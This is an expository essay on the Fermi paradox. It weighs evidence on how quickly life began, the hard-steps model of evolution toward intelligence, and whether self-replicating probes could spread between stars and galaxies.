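
Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long observers take to evolve. The astronomer David Kipping estimated it together with the rate of abiogenesis in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020). He treats abiogenesis and the evolution of intelligence as chance events, the second possible only after the first. Both must happen within the Earth's habitable lifetime, which he puts at 5.3 billion years, made up of 4.4 billion so far and 0.9 billion more before falling carbon dioxide kills the plants.

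Suppose that both events are very slow. Every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than H is then equally likely, and on a graph these pairs fill a triangle of area H²/2. Life must have begun some time before its first trace, so each waiting time is uncertain by t, and the pairs that match Earth's history fill a square of area t². The probability of our history is 2t²/H². If life instead starts almost at once, only the wait for intelligence varies, and the probability is t/H. The odds in favor of a fast origin are

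$$\frac{t/H}{2t^2/H^2} = \frac{H}{2t}$$

This equals Spiegel and Turner's T/t with T set to half the habitable lifetime, or 2.65 billion years. Kipping shows that the odds rise if intelligence evolves faster, so H/2t is a minimum within his model. (A slightly different formula applies when t is above about 0.9 billion years.)

His undisputed data, microfossils 3.465 billion years old, give odds of 2.8 to 1. Unusually light carbon in a 4.1-billion-year-old zircon crystal raises the odds to 8.7 to 1, though the carbon may or may not come from living things.

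To estimate how often intelligence evolves, Kipping imagined rerunning Earth's history many times and asked in what fraction of the reruns it would appear. His prior put most of the weight on fractions near 0 or near 1. The dates when life and intelligence appeared on Earth favor rare intelligence by about 3 to 2. He notes that rare intelligence would fit a simple resolution of the Fermi paradox, but he considers the evidence too weak to discourage searches.

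Kipping calls his analysis objective because people with different priors would agree on the odds H/2t, and therefore on how much to update their beliefs. Their conclusions could still differ widely, as in the example of 7 to 1.

### The last universal common ancestor

All known cells share a genetic code and much of their machinery, so biologists infer that they descend from a last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. Life must be at least as old as LUCA. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) estimated that LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, with a 95% range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion.

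Moody and colleagues dated LUCA with a molecular clock, which converts the number of differences between related genes into time. LUCA is hard to date because it sits at the root of the family tree, where errors accumulate, so they used five pairs of genes produced by duplications before LUCA. A tree built from such a pair contains LUCA twice, once on each side of the duplication, so each fossil date can calibrate both sides. They used 13 calibrations and required LUCA to be older than 2.95 billion years and, with a little leeway, younger than the impact that formed the Moon 4.51 billion years ago.

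In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) put this date into his formula. A delay of 0.2 billion years gives odds of 13 to 1 in favor of rapid abiogenesis, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians conventionally call strong evidence.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Delay after first oceans | Odds for a fast origin |
|---|---|---|---|
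| Microfossils, Western Australia | 3.465 | 0.94 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites (layered microbial mounds), Greenland | 3.7 | 0.70 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Light carbon in zircon | 4.1 | 0.30 | 8.7 to 1 |
| LUCA, by molecular clock | 4.2 | 0.20 | 13 to 1 |

The odds barely depend on how long the Earth stays habitable. Estimates of the remaining time run from about 100 million years, the figure in *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), to 1.8 billion, and the odds stay above 11 to 1 across that range. They depend much more on whether intelligence was a single chance event. If it took several slow steps, the 2 in H/2t becomes the number of steps plus one, by the same geometry. Four slow steps after the origin of life would reduce the odds from 13 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

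### Whether the dates hold up

The more disputable the evidence in the table, the higher the odds. Kipping warns that the LUCA date may not survive scrutiny, and his error range for the odds, 9.9 to 18.4, starts just below the threshold for strong evidence. Moody and colleagues also give a wider composite range for LUCA, from 3.94 to 4.52 billion years ago. The youngest date in that range gives odds of 5.7 to 1, and the oldest is before the Moon formed.

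Molecular clocks may be biased toward old dates. *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* reports that, without a maximum age set by the age of the Earth, the usual assumption that evolution keeps a steady average pace makes the aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases at least 3 billion years older than the planet. These enzymes help translate genes into proteins. Early evolution was presumably much faster than the clock assumes. Two of the five gene pairs that Moody and colleagues used belong to this group, so their date may depend partly on the maximum age they set, when it should come from the genes.

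Molecular clocks and geological evidence also give different dates for later events. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, notes that some clocks place the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis 3.5 to 3.2 billion years ago, whereas most geological evidence points to 3.2 to 2.8 billion. The clock in *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* is based on the assumption that LUCA lived between 4.4 and 3.5 billion years ago. On Kipping's formula, a date of 3.5 billion years ago would bring the odds back to about 3 to 1.

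LUCA's complexity makes the early date more surprising. Moody and colleagues infer that LUCA was comparable to modern bacteria, with about 2,600 proteins and an early immune system against viruses. Goldman and Becerra (2024), in *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, point out that if the date is correct, this complexity may have evolved within 100 to 200 million years. Either evolution was extraordinarily fast at that stage, or LUCA is younger than the molecular-clock estimate.

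### One planet, and perhaps an unusual one

A constant λ is a strong assumption. Spiegel and Turner allow that abiogenesis might need conditions found only on a young planet. If those conditions lasted only 400 million years after the first oceans formed, life had to start within that time or not at all, and a delay of 200 million years would favor a high λ over a low one by only 2 to 1. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) offers some support for a longer opportunity, because the lifeless Earth it models keeps a habitable surface for billions of years. But life may not be able to begin everywhere it could survive.

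The rate may also differ from planet to planet. If it does, observers are more likely to live where the rate is high, as Spiegel and Turner note, so the Earth's rate would overstate the average. Suppose that one rocky planet in a trillion has the right minerals and chemistry, that life starts there within 100 million years, and that it never starts anywhere else. Any inhabitants of those planets would find evidence in their rocks that life started early. It therefore matters that Kipping's title refers only to "Earth analogs". He says that such planets could be incredibly rare and that his result doesn't show that life is common.

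Life might have begun elsewhere and travelled here, in which case the Earth's rocks record its arrival. Kipping considers Mars, which could have had oceans 4.5 billion years ago. An origin there would have given life more time to begin, which lowers the odds to about 9 to 1. He also estimates that an object from another star hits the Earth about once every 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have to carry living organisms for one to have seeded the Earth in time. His estimate uses the number density of objects like 'Oumuamua, the first interstellar object that astronomers detected, and leaves out smaller fragments and deliberate seeding.

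### Whether our existence is evidence too

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, agrees that the early date proves little, but thinks that the existence of life on Earth is strong evidence that abiogenesis is fast. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it is no evidence, since we were bound to find ourselves on a planet with life whether abiogenesis is easy or hard. Whitmire replies that we can still ask how probable life on Earth was before it began, just as we can ask how probable three heads in a row were before the coin was tossed. Life was nearly certain to appear on Earth if abiogenesis is much faster than the lifetime of a habitable planet, but had a chance below one in ten if it is much slower. Someone who started at even odds would therefore end with odds above 10 to 1 in favor of fast abiogenesis, or a probability above 91%.

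The comparison works only if someone chose the coin before tossing it, and nobody chose the Earth before life began there. Even if life starts at a very slow rate, it will start somewhere given enough planets, and whoever evolves there will ask the same question. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) account for this in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* by multiplying a likelihood like Kipping's by 1 − e<sup>-NλH</sup>, the chance that life arises on at least one of N habitable planets. With many planets, this factor stays close to 1 until the rate λ is so low that the whole universe would probably be lifeless. Our existence therefore rules out only the very lowest rates, and Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start doesn't exclude pessimistic ones.

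### Where a fast origin would put the filter

Odds of 3 or 13 to 1 can matter a good deal to someone who started out thinking fast and slow origins equally likely. The rough bell-curve calculation for *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which put half the weight on a fast origin, gave a 39% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Kipping's odds lower that to about 20% with the microfossils and 6% with the LUCA date. But if the curve's center is moved down by one standard deviation, or 50 orders of magnitude, the chance is still about 26% even with the LUCA date. The origin of life remains a candidate for the filter because the evidence makes a slow origin less likely but doesn't limit how slow it could be.

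If LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, life had by then progressed from the first self-copying molecule to complex, bacteria-like cells with DNA and proteins. That would weaken both the worry that life elsewhere never starts and the worry that it usually gets stuck at a simpler RNA stage.

That would improve the chances of finding microbes elsewhere but worsen the outlook for our future. To use invented numbers again, someone who is sure there is one main filter might give 60% to the origin of life, 20% to everything else in our past, including the rarity of suitable planets, and 20% to a late filter. Evidence of 13 to 1 against a slow origin would cut the probability for the origin of life to about 10% and raise the other two to about 45% each. Evidence of 2.8 to 1 would raise the probability of a late filter only to about 33%.

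In this calculation, life's early start doesn't make a late filter more likely relative to a filter at a past step other than the origin of life. If suitable planets are rare enough, the filter is behind us however quickly life starts on them. It could also lie in the roughly 4 billion years of evolution between LUCA and humanity.

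## How many unlikely steps led to intelligent life

Evolution from LUCA to humans took most of Earth's habitable lifetime. The physicist Brandon Carter saw this as a sign that our evolution was very improbable, and his argument gives a way to estimate how many improbable steps it involved.

### Carter's coincidence

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared the nearly 5 billion years that intelligent life took to appear on Earth with the roughly 10 billion years that the Sun can burn hydrogen steadily, which Carter took as the planet's habitable lifetime. These times differ by a factor of only about two, but they could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand or a million, because mutation and natural selection determine the first and nuclear physics determines the second.

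Carter asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligence on a planet that stayed habitable forever. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years, we should have appeared while the Earth was young. If the two were about equal, that would be a coincidence. If the average is far longer, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and observers live only on the few where it evolved in time. Those observers would typically find, as we do, that it had taken a large part of their planet's habitable lifetime. Carter concluded that the third possibility was the most likely.

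He attributed the long wait to hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007), he compares them to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy with time for hundreds of throws but hard with time for only a dozen.

### How chance and timing depend on the number of steps

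Suppose that n hard steps have to happen in order, and that each happens at a constant rate λ once the previous one is complete. The chance that a single hard step happens within a habitable window of length T is about λT. The chance that all n happen is about

$$P \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, T^n}{n!}$$

The formula contains T<sup>n</sup> because each of the n steps could happen at any time in the habitable window, and n! because the steps must happen in one particular order. With four hard steps, doubling the length of the window makes success 16 times as likely.

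When every rate is very low, all timetables that fit into the window are about equally likely. On the planets that succeed, the dates of the steps are therefore like n points scattered at random along a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, which are the waits for the n steps and the time left over at the end. No piece is special, so each has an average length of

$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

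Suppose one step takes 50 billion years on average, another takes 50 trillion, and both must happen within a window of 5.4 billion years. The slower step is about a thousand times less likely to happen in time. But on planets where both happen in time, each takes about 1.8 billion years on average, leaving another 1.8 billion years in the window. We can therefore use the timing of the steps to estimate roughly how many there were, but not how hard they were.

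Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and each would take much longer than a lifetime to appear in any given cell. Almost no cell acquires them all, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. The risk rises as a power of age, and researchers sometimes use the exponent to infer the number of mutations.

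### Counting the Earth's steps

If a gap has its average length, the number of hard steps is T divided by the gap, minus one. With Carter's original figures, about half of a 10-billion-year window remained, which gave one step, or perhaps two. Climate models have since shown that the brightening Sun will end complex life much sooner. Hanson and colleagues use a window of 5.4 billion years with 1.1 billion remaining, and about 0.4 billion between the first habitable conditions and the first life. These two gaps give

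$$\frac{5.4}{1.1} - 1 \approx 3.9 \qquad\qquad \frac{5.4}{0.4} - 1 = 12.5$$

One suggested middle estimate is at least six steps. In *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, Watson (2008) derived the probability distribution for the date of each step. His best guess was four steps, with a maximum below ten. Carter's revised estimate was five steps if life began on Earth, or six if it began on Mars and travelled here.

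These numbers are imprecise because individual gaps vary widely around their average and we have data from only one planet. We can't rule out either a single hard step or 12. With one, 1.1 billion years or less would remain in about 20% of cases, and with 12, at least 1.1 billion years would remain in about 6%.

The estimate of 12.5 also assumes that the origin of life was a hard step. If it was easy, life would have started quickly however many hard steps followed, so the gap of 0.4 billion years can't be used to count them. If it was one of four hard steps, life would still start that early on about a quarter of the successful planets.

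The time remaining for life on Earth is also uncertain. In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) explain that a longer future implies proportionally fewer hard steps. If 1.8 billion years remain, near the upper end of current estimates, the window grows to 6.1 billion years and the formula gives 2.4 steps. They add that even one step could make intelligence extremely rare, because a hard step can be arbitrarily improbable.

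### Which steps they might be

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps at all. To identify the usual candidates, Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists, and five transitions came up most often:

| Transition | Lists that include it | Approximate date (billion years ago) |
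|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 of 8 | 3.5 or earlier |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 of 8 | 2.4 or earlier |
| Eukaryotic cells (complex cells with a nucleus) | 6 of 8 | 1.7 |
| Multicellular animals | 4 of 8 | 0.6 |
| Human intelligence | 8 of 8 | present |

To qualify, a transition must have been necessary for us to exist and have happened only once. Anything that happened repeatedly can't be very improbable. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, for example, so no list should include them.

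The five dates are fairly evenly spaced, with the longest gap only two to three times the shortest. This is weak evidence for the model, although its supporters count it in the model's favor. Under the model, the gaps are equal only on average, and dates scattered at random usually leave some gaps much longer than others. Four random gaps would be within a factor of three of one another only about 10% of the time. Some authors also use even spacing to choose their candidates, so the even spacing of their lists can't confirm the model. Watson, for instance, rules out clusters of early transitions because the model makes them unlikely.

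### Estimating how hard the steps were

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) fixed the number of transitions at four: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. It then used their dates to estimate how long each would take on average.

They started with the same kind of prior that Spiegel and Turner preferred, with expected waiting times ranging from about five minutes to 10<sup>19</sup> years. They then calculated how probable the dates of the transitions on Earth are for each combination of waiting times, counting only planets where all the transitions finish in time.

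The table shows their probability that a planet like the Earth has a better than 1 in 100, 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> or 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> chance of producing intelligence:

| Transitions included | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> | Better than 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 0.22% | 5.9% | 30% |
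| All four | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |
| All four, prior only | 18% | 39% | 71% |

They estimate that the observable universe has about 10<sup>24</sup> stars. Counting all four transitions, they calculate from this an 89% probability that intelligence is too rare for us to expect even one other case. This may be an overestimate, because the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually, so sex and eukaryotic cells may have been one transition. Counting them as one lowers the probability to 70%.

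The fossil record rules out fast transitions. If eukaryotic cells took 100 million years to evolve on average, a wait of at least 2 billion years would have a probability of e<sup>-20</sup>. But neither the fossil record nor life's early start can show whether a transition is slow or extremely slow. The estimated rarity of intelligence therefore depends on the longest wait the prior allows. In the three-transition version, that limit would have to be lowered from 10<sup>19</sup> years to about 40 billion for there to be even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than 10% chance of evolving.

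Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable, since any transition might require a rare combination of many parts. This argument is most convincing for the origin of life, when there was no natural selection to help. They suggest that language may also have needed an unlikely combination, in this case of neutral mutations, but other researchers think it evolved gradually through natural selection, as the eye did.

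Their calculation also gives no weight to our existence. The self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses that predict more observers in our situation, would reverse the result.

### Unique but not improbable

Mills and colleagues question whether something that happened once must have been improbable. They offer two other explanations.

The first organisms to make a transition may have prevented others from making it later. Bacteria evolved two ways to get energy from light, one based on chlorophyll and one on a different pigment, retinal. The two groups use light in complementary ways, so they can coexist, but each may have kept newcomers with a similar system from getting established. Organisms that make a transition can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and photosynthesis later added it, so life could hardly begin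 the same way again.

Alternatively, a transition may have happened several times and left only one set of survivors. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic organelles by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as unique, until they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

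In 2006, the paleontologist Geerat Vermeij found that innovations thought to have evolved only once tend to be much older than those known to have evolved repeatedly. We would expect this pattern if evidence of other early instances had been lost. Some of the oldest fossils classed as eukaryotes may come from separate mergers of simple cells that left no living descendants.

This is a good reason to doubt any particular candidate. But except for *Paulinella* and a few similar cases, the extra origins are hypothetical, and a lack of fossils can't show that they happened. The argument is also stronger for some steps than for others. Complex multicellular life evolved in at least four groups besides animals, though without animals' ability to engulf other cells. Crows make and use tools, and Neanderthals may have had an intelligence much like ours before we displaced them, but we know of no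 other lineage that built a technological civilization.

### Waiting for oxygen

If there were no hard steps, why did we appear so late? Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed us. Mills and colleagues reply that the Earth was not fit for us until recently, mainly because it lacked oxygen:

| | Oxygen needed (share of today's level) | When the air had enough |
|---|---|---|
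| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001–0.4% | by about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | 0.1–1% | disputed, but not before the first rise in oxygen |
| Humans | 53–59% | reliably since 420–400 million years ago |
| Open fires | about 88% | around the same time |

The figure for humans comes from the oxygen pressure at the highest permanent settlements. By this measure, humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history. If the window for humans opened 0.4 billion years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years, we appeared about a quarter of the way through it, which is not late.

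Life began and photosynthesis evolved before oxygen was plentiful, so oxygen levels can't explain the timing of either. Mills and colleagues suggest that photosynthesis may not have been able to evolve until the oceans cooled or more land emerged, but the temperature of the early oceans is disputed. They present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

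### How much the delays explain

Carter had already considered oxygen in 2007. He argued that life itself produced it, through photosynthesis and the burial of carbon from dead organisms, so a wait for oxygen could be a wait for a hard step in evolution. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis existed, oxygen may have been bound to accumulate, and in some models of the Earth's chemistry it rises without any improbable event. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether oxygen was likely to accumulate in time on other planets.

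Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the idea by assuming that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until those vertebrates appeared. This made fast transitions more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability was still on chances below 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>. Much of that probability comes from the prior. The limit that Spiegel and Turner derived for the origin of life also applies here. Intelligence arrived 0.4 billion years into a window of 1.5 billion, which favors a fast final step by at most 1.5 ÷ 0.4, or about 4 to 1.

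The two views can also be combined. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, adds periods after a hard step during which the next one can't happen because the planet is still changing. If these delays add up to Δ, only T − Δ is left for the random waits, and the average time remaining at the end becomes

$$\frac{T - \Delta}{n+1}$$

Watson allows about 0.5 billion years between photosynthesis and the first lasting rise in oxygen, and 1 billion or more between the first eukaryotes and the upheavals that preceded large animals. With a total delay (Δ) of 1.5 billion years and a window of 5.7 billion years, the estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. He picks photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells and human intelligence as the hard steps. He includes human intelligence because he sees no reason why a technological species could not have evolved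 at any time in the past 500 million years.

By his formula, each extra billion years of delay removes slightly less than one step. To remove every step, the delays would have to fill almost all of the 4.6 billion years before we appeared. That is possible, but it brings back a form of Carter's coincidence, because the time a planet takes to become fit for intelligence would have to be close to the time its star allows. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth may have been slow and that other planets could be faster. If so, civilizations should be common on those planets, and we would be among the latecomers.

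### What could settle it

Telescopes that can analyze the air of distant planets offer the clearest test. If photosynthesis was a hard step, oxygen-rich air produced by life should be extremely rare, even if microbes are common. If there were no hard steps, most inhabited planets should develop oxygen-rich air given enough time. Some lifeless processes also release oxygen, so Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it. Because the two gases destroy each other, finding both would suggest that life keeps replacing them.

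A lack of oxygen would be harder to interpret. Photosynthesis might be rare, or it might be common on planets whose rocks and volcanic gases absorb all the oxygen it makes. Finding oxygen would show only that evolution often reaches photosynthesis, not that it goes on to produce complex cells or intelligence. Evidence about those steps would have to come mostly from Earth. Fossils showing that eukaryotic cells evolved a second time, independently, would rule out an extremely long expected wait for that step. Similarly, finding a form of life unrelated to ours would rule out an extremely long expected wait for the origin of life.

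### What this means for an early filter

A series of hard steps isn't necessarily a Great Filter. If there were four, each with an expected wait of 54 billion years (ten times the habitable window), about one habitable planet in 240,000 would complete them in time. A galaxy with a billion such planets would still produce some 4,000 civilizations. To reach the one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> that Hanson's argument requires, each of the four steps would need an expected wait of about 430 trillion years. The timing of the steps on Earth would look the same in both cases, so Carter's argument makes an early filter plausible but doesn't show that there is one strong enough to explain why we see no other civilizations.

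If Mills and colleagues are right, evolution accounts for much less of the Great Filter. They describe the filter as depending on the hard-steps model, but Hanson inferred it from the absence of expanding civilizations, which would need explaining even if every step in evolution were easy. An early filter could still lie in a planet's starting conditions. The Earth's size, composition and distance from the Sun were fixed at the start, and a planet that began with the wrong ones may never have had a chance of producing intelligent life. Such a condition doesn't affect the timing of later steps, so Carter's method can't detect it, however improbable it was. But if planets like the Earth are common and usually produce something like us, the filter is probably ahead of us.

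## Whether machines could spread between stars and galaxies

We can infer little about how rare civilizations are from an empty sky unless they could have spread far enough for us to notice. If interstellar travel doesn't work, there could be thousands of civilizations confined to their home planets, and the filter would simply be distance. Hart and Tipler estimated how long it would take to cross one galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy they could ever reach from here. The most energy-intensive of their main scenarios would use six hours of the Sun's output.

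The energy is the least doubtful part. A probe of mass m and speed v has a kinetic energy of

$$E = (\gamma - 1)mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where c is the speed of light. At half light speed γ is 1.155, so one kilogram carries about 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, or nearly 4 billion kilowatt-hours. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules every second, enough in principle to bring 27 million tonnes to that speed. The hard part is collecting the energy and building something that can use it.

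### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg would collect the energy with a swarm of mirrors that orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that radius, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square meter. A sheet of iron with that mass would be half a millimeter thick, which is more than a thin mirror needs. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

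The plan relies on a feedback loop in which solar collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. It begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of that power throws rock into space, and half of the rock becomes new collectors five years later. On these figures, the first square kilometer lifts about 33 kilograms of rock a second, enough in five years for about 670 square kilometers of new collectors. Six rounds of growth at this rate would produce more than enough collectors to cover the sphere. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. Even if each collector led to only ten more per round, the job would take less than a century.

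"Eternity in Six Hours" underestimates the problem of heat. It assumes that processing and waste use nine joules for every joule spent lifting material off Mercury. If all of that came out as heat at the planet during the last four years of dismantling, each square meter of Mercury would have to shed more than 20 times as much heat as a square meter of the Sun's surface. Keeping the ground at 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C) would stretch the work to about 100,000 years. Processing the material in orbit would shorten this. So would building a smaller swarm, and one that covered a hundredth of the sphere would only lengthen launching from six hours to 25 days. But even 100,000 years is only one part in 100,000 of the galaxy's age.

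### Launching, stopping and surviving the dust

Fixed launchers, such as lasers or coilguns (rows of electromagnets that accelerate a projectile), would bring the probes up to speed, so the probes would need no fuel for departure. The launchers would lose half of the energy they use. Each probe carries a replicator, which lands on an asteroid and builds copies. Armstrong and Sandberg set the replicator's mass at 30 grams by comparison with acorns, the smallest of which weigh a gram and can still grow into trees that produce more acorns.

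Stopping is expensive because the probe has to carry its braking fuel, and the fuel that slows down that fuel. The ratio of launch mass to final mass is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{c}{u}\,\text{artanh}\,\frac{v}{c}\right)$$

where u is the speed of the exhaust. For a fission rocket u is about 4% of light speed. Stopping from 50% of light speed then takes about a million times the replicator's mass, or 31 tonnes for 30 grams. From 80% it would take 32 million tonnes, so faster probes need fusion or antimatter.

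At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust that weighs about a billionth of a gram hits like a hand grenade. The plan assumes that a probe can survive anything weaker and has a cross-section of one square centimeter. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous particles per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40. (Even 40 would miss about a quarter of those galaxies.) At lower speeds the trips are shorter and the same dust does less damage, so two probes per galaxy are enough. Dust is much thicker inside galaxies, so the launches might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way.

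| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Farthest reach, in today's distances (light-years) | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Time to power all launches with the full swarm | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

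These probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, because the only drawback of a longer trip through empty space is the extra time. On arrival, each replicator builds a swarm of its own and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

### Why some galaxies are out of reach

The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, distances in the far future will double about every 11 billion years. On a map of the galaxies drawn to today's scale, light covers half as much distance per year after each doubling. The distances it covers in successive doubling periods then add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds a fixed total, so some galaxies are too far away for anything launched today ever to reach. Expansion also slows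 a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, which is why a probe launched at 50% of light speed gets less than a third as far as one launched at 99%. Even the faster probe could reach only about 2% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe.

The same equations, run backwards, give the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. Hart had to explain only why nobody had come from elsewhere in our own galaxy. Probes that left 2 billion years ago at half light speed could have come from 2.6 million galaxies. If they left 5 billion years ago at 99% of light speed, they could have come from 388 million.

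Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that this sharpens the paradox considerably, though how much depends on how uncertain one already was about the odds of life. A filter that explains the silence of millions of galaxies must be six to nine orders of magnitude stronger than one that explains only the Milky Way's. That is a large increase for anyone who thinks the odds of life are known to within a few powers of ten. But in the model that Sandberg later published with Drexler and Ord, the uncertainty about the origin of life alone spans some 200 orders of magnitude, so another six to nine make little difference.

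### Weak points in the design

Armstrong and Sandberg consider fuel efficiency and dust the most vulnerable parts of their plan. They assume that a fission rocket achieves 90% of its theoretical efficiency, although the reactor designs they cite achieve a little over half. At 50%, the launch mass rises about a hundredfold and the 30 minutes become two days, which is still very little time.

A worse problem is that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium, so a fission rocket can't keep burning until only 30 grams are left. A heavier replicator would avoid this. They also considered a 500-tonne replicator, the size carried by a much larger starship in a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas, and calculated that the fission launches would then take 938 years. But each probe would need about 500 million tonnes of fuel to stop such a replicator, and the whole fleet would need some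 40,000 times as much uranium as they estimate Mercury contains. Mercury's uranium would be enough for fewer than 6,000 probes. Those could still seed a few thousand galaxies and spread from there, so the plan would still work, but more slowly.

The dust calculation has a similar flaw. With a cross-section of one square centimeter, 35 tonnes of uranium would be a rod about 18 kilometers long. A shorter, thicker probe would meet far more dust, though it could survive harder impacts and carry a shield. Armstrong and Sandberg worry that ten times as many large particles would make it hard to get beyond our neighboring galaxies. But by their own formula, it would then take only two or three probes at 99% of light speed to reach a galaxy 300 million light-years away, though some 10<sup>15</sup> to reach the farthest ones.

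"Eternity in Six Hours" leaves the launcher largely undesigned. A coilgun that accelerated its load at a million times Earth's gravity would need a barrel 1.4 million kilometers long, about the diameter of the Sun, to reach half the speed of light, though lasers would need no barrel. Reaching even a nearby large galaxy would also take millions of years, and no machine has ever worked after a journey that long. The paper argues that a probe that can lie inert between stars can probably lie inert for longer, which is reasonable but untested.

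Most of these problems shrink or disappear inside our own galaxy. A fission rocket arriving at 1% of light speed needs only about 30% of its mass as fuel to stop. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe at that speed has 12.5 million kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometer of solar collector near the Earth could gather in hours. Travel between galaxies may be impractical, but travel between stars would need much less new engineering.

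### Gaps in a settled galaxy

Even if travel between stars is easy, settlers might not go everywhere. *The Fermi Paradox* (Landis, 1998) applies percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through porous rock. In its model, ships have a maximum range, and each new colony either becomes a colonizer, with probability P, or permanently stays at home. If P is below a critical value, colonies that stay at home eventually surround the colonizers and the expansion stops. If P is well above it, settlers fill the galaxy except for small voids. Near the critical value, settled and empty regions can be of any size. On a grid where every star has six neighbors, the critical value is about 0.31. Landis set P at one-third, so his example is very near the critical value, where large voids are most likely.

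The model's weak assumption is that a colony never changes its decision about whether to expand. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reran the model with colonies that sometimes die or change their minds. Dead colonies leave holes in the shell, and if colonies have any chance of changing their minds, however small, they eventually fill the whole grid. A different simulation, described in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), produced no void inside settled space wider than about 30 light-years. If we lived in a void that small, our neighbors would probably have noticed our radio signals by now.

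These models also treat the stars as stationary. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) includes their motion, at typical speeds of 30 kilometers per second. A settlement with no suitable system in range can wait for one to drift by, so a settlement front doesn't stall for long. The fastest stars, at about 100 kilometers per second, would carry settlements across the galaxy within 300 million years even if the ships were no faster than Voyager 1 and few systems were worth settling.

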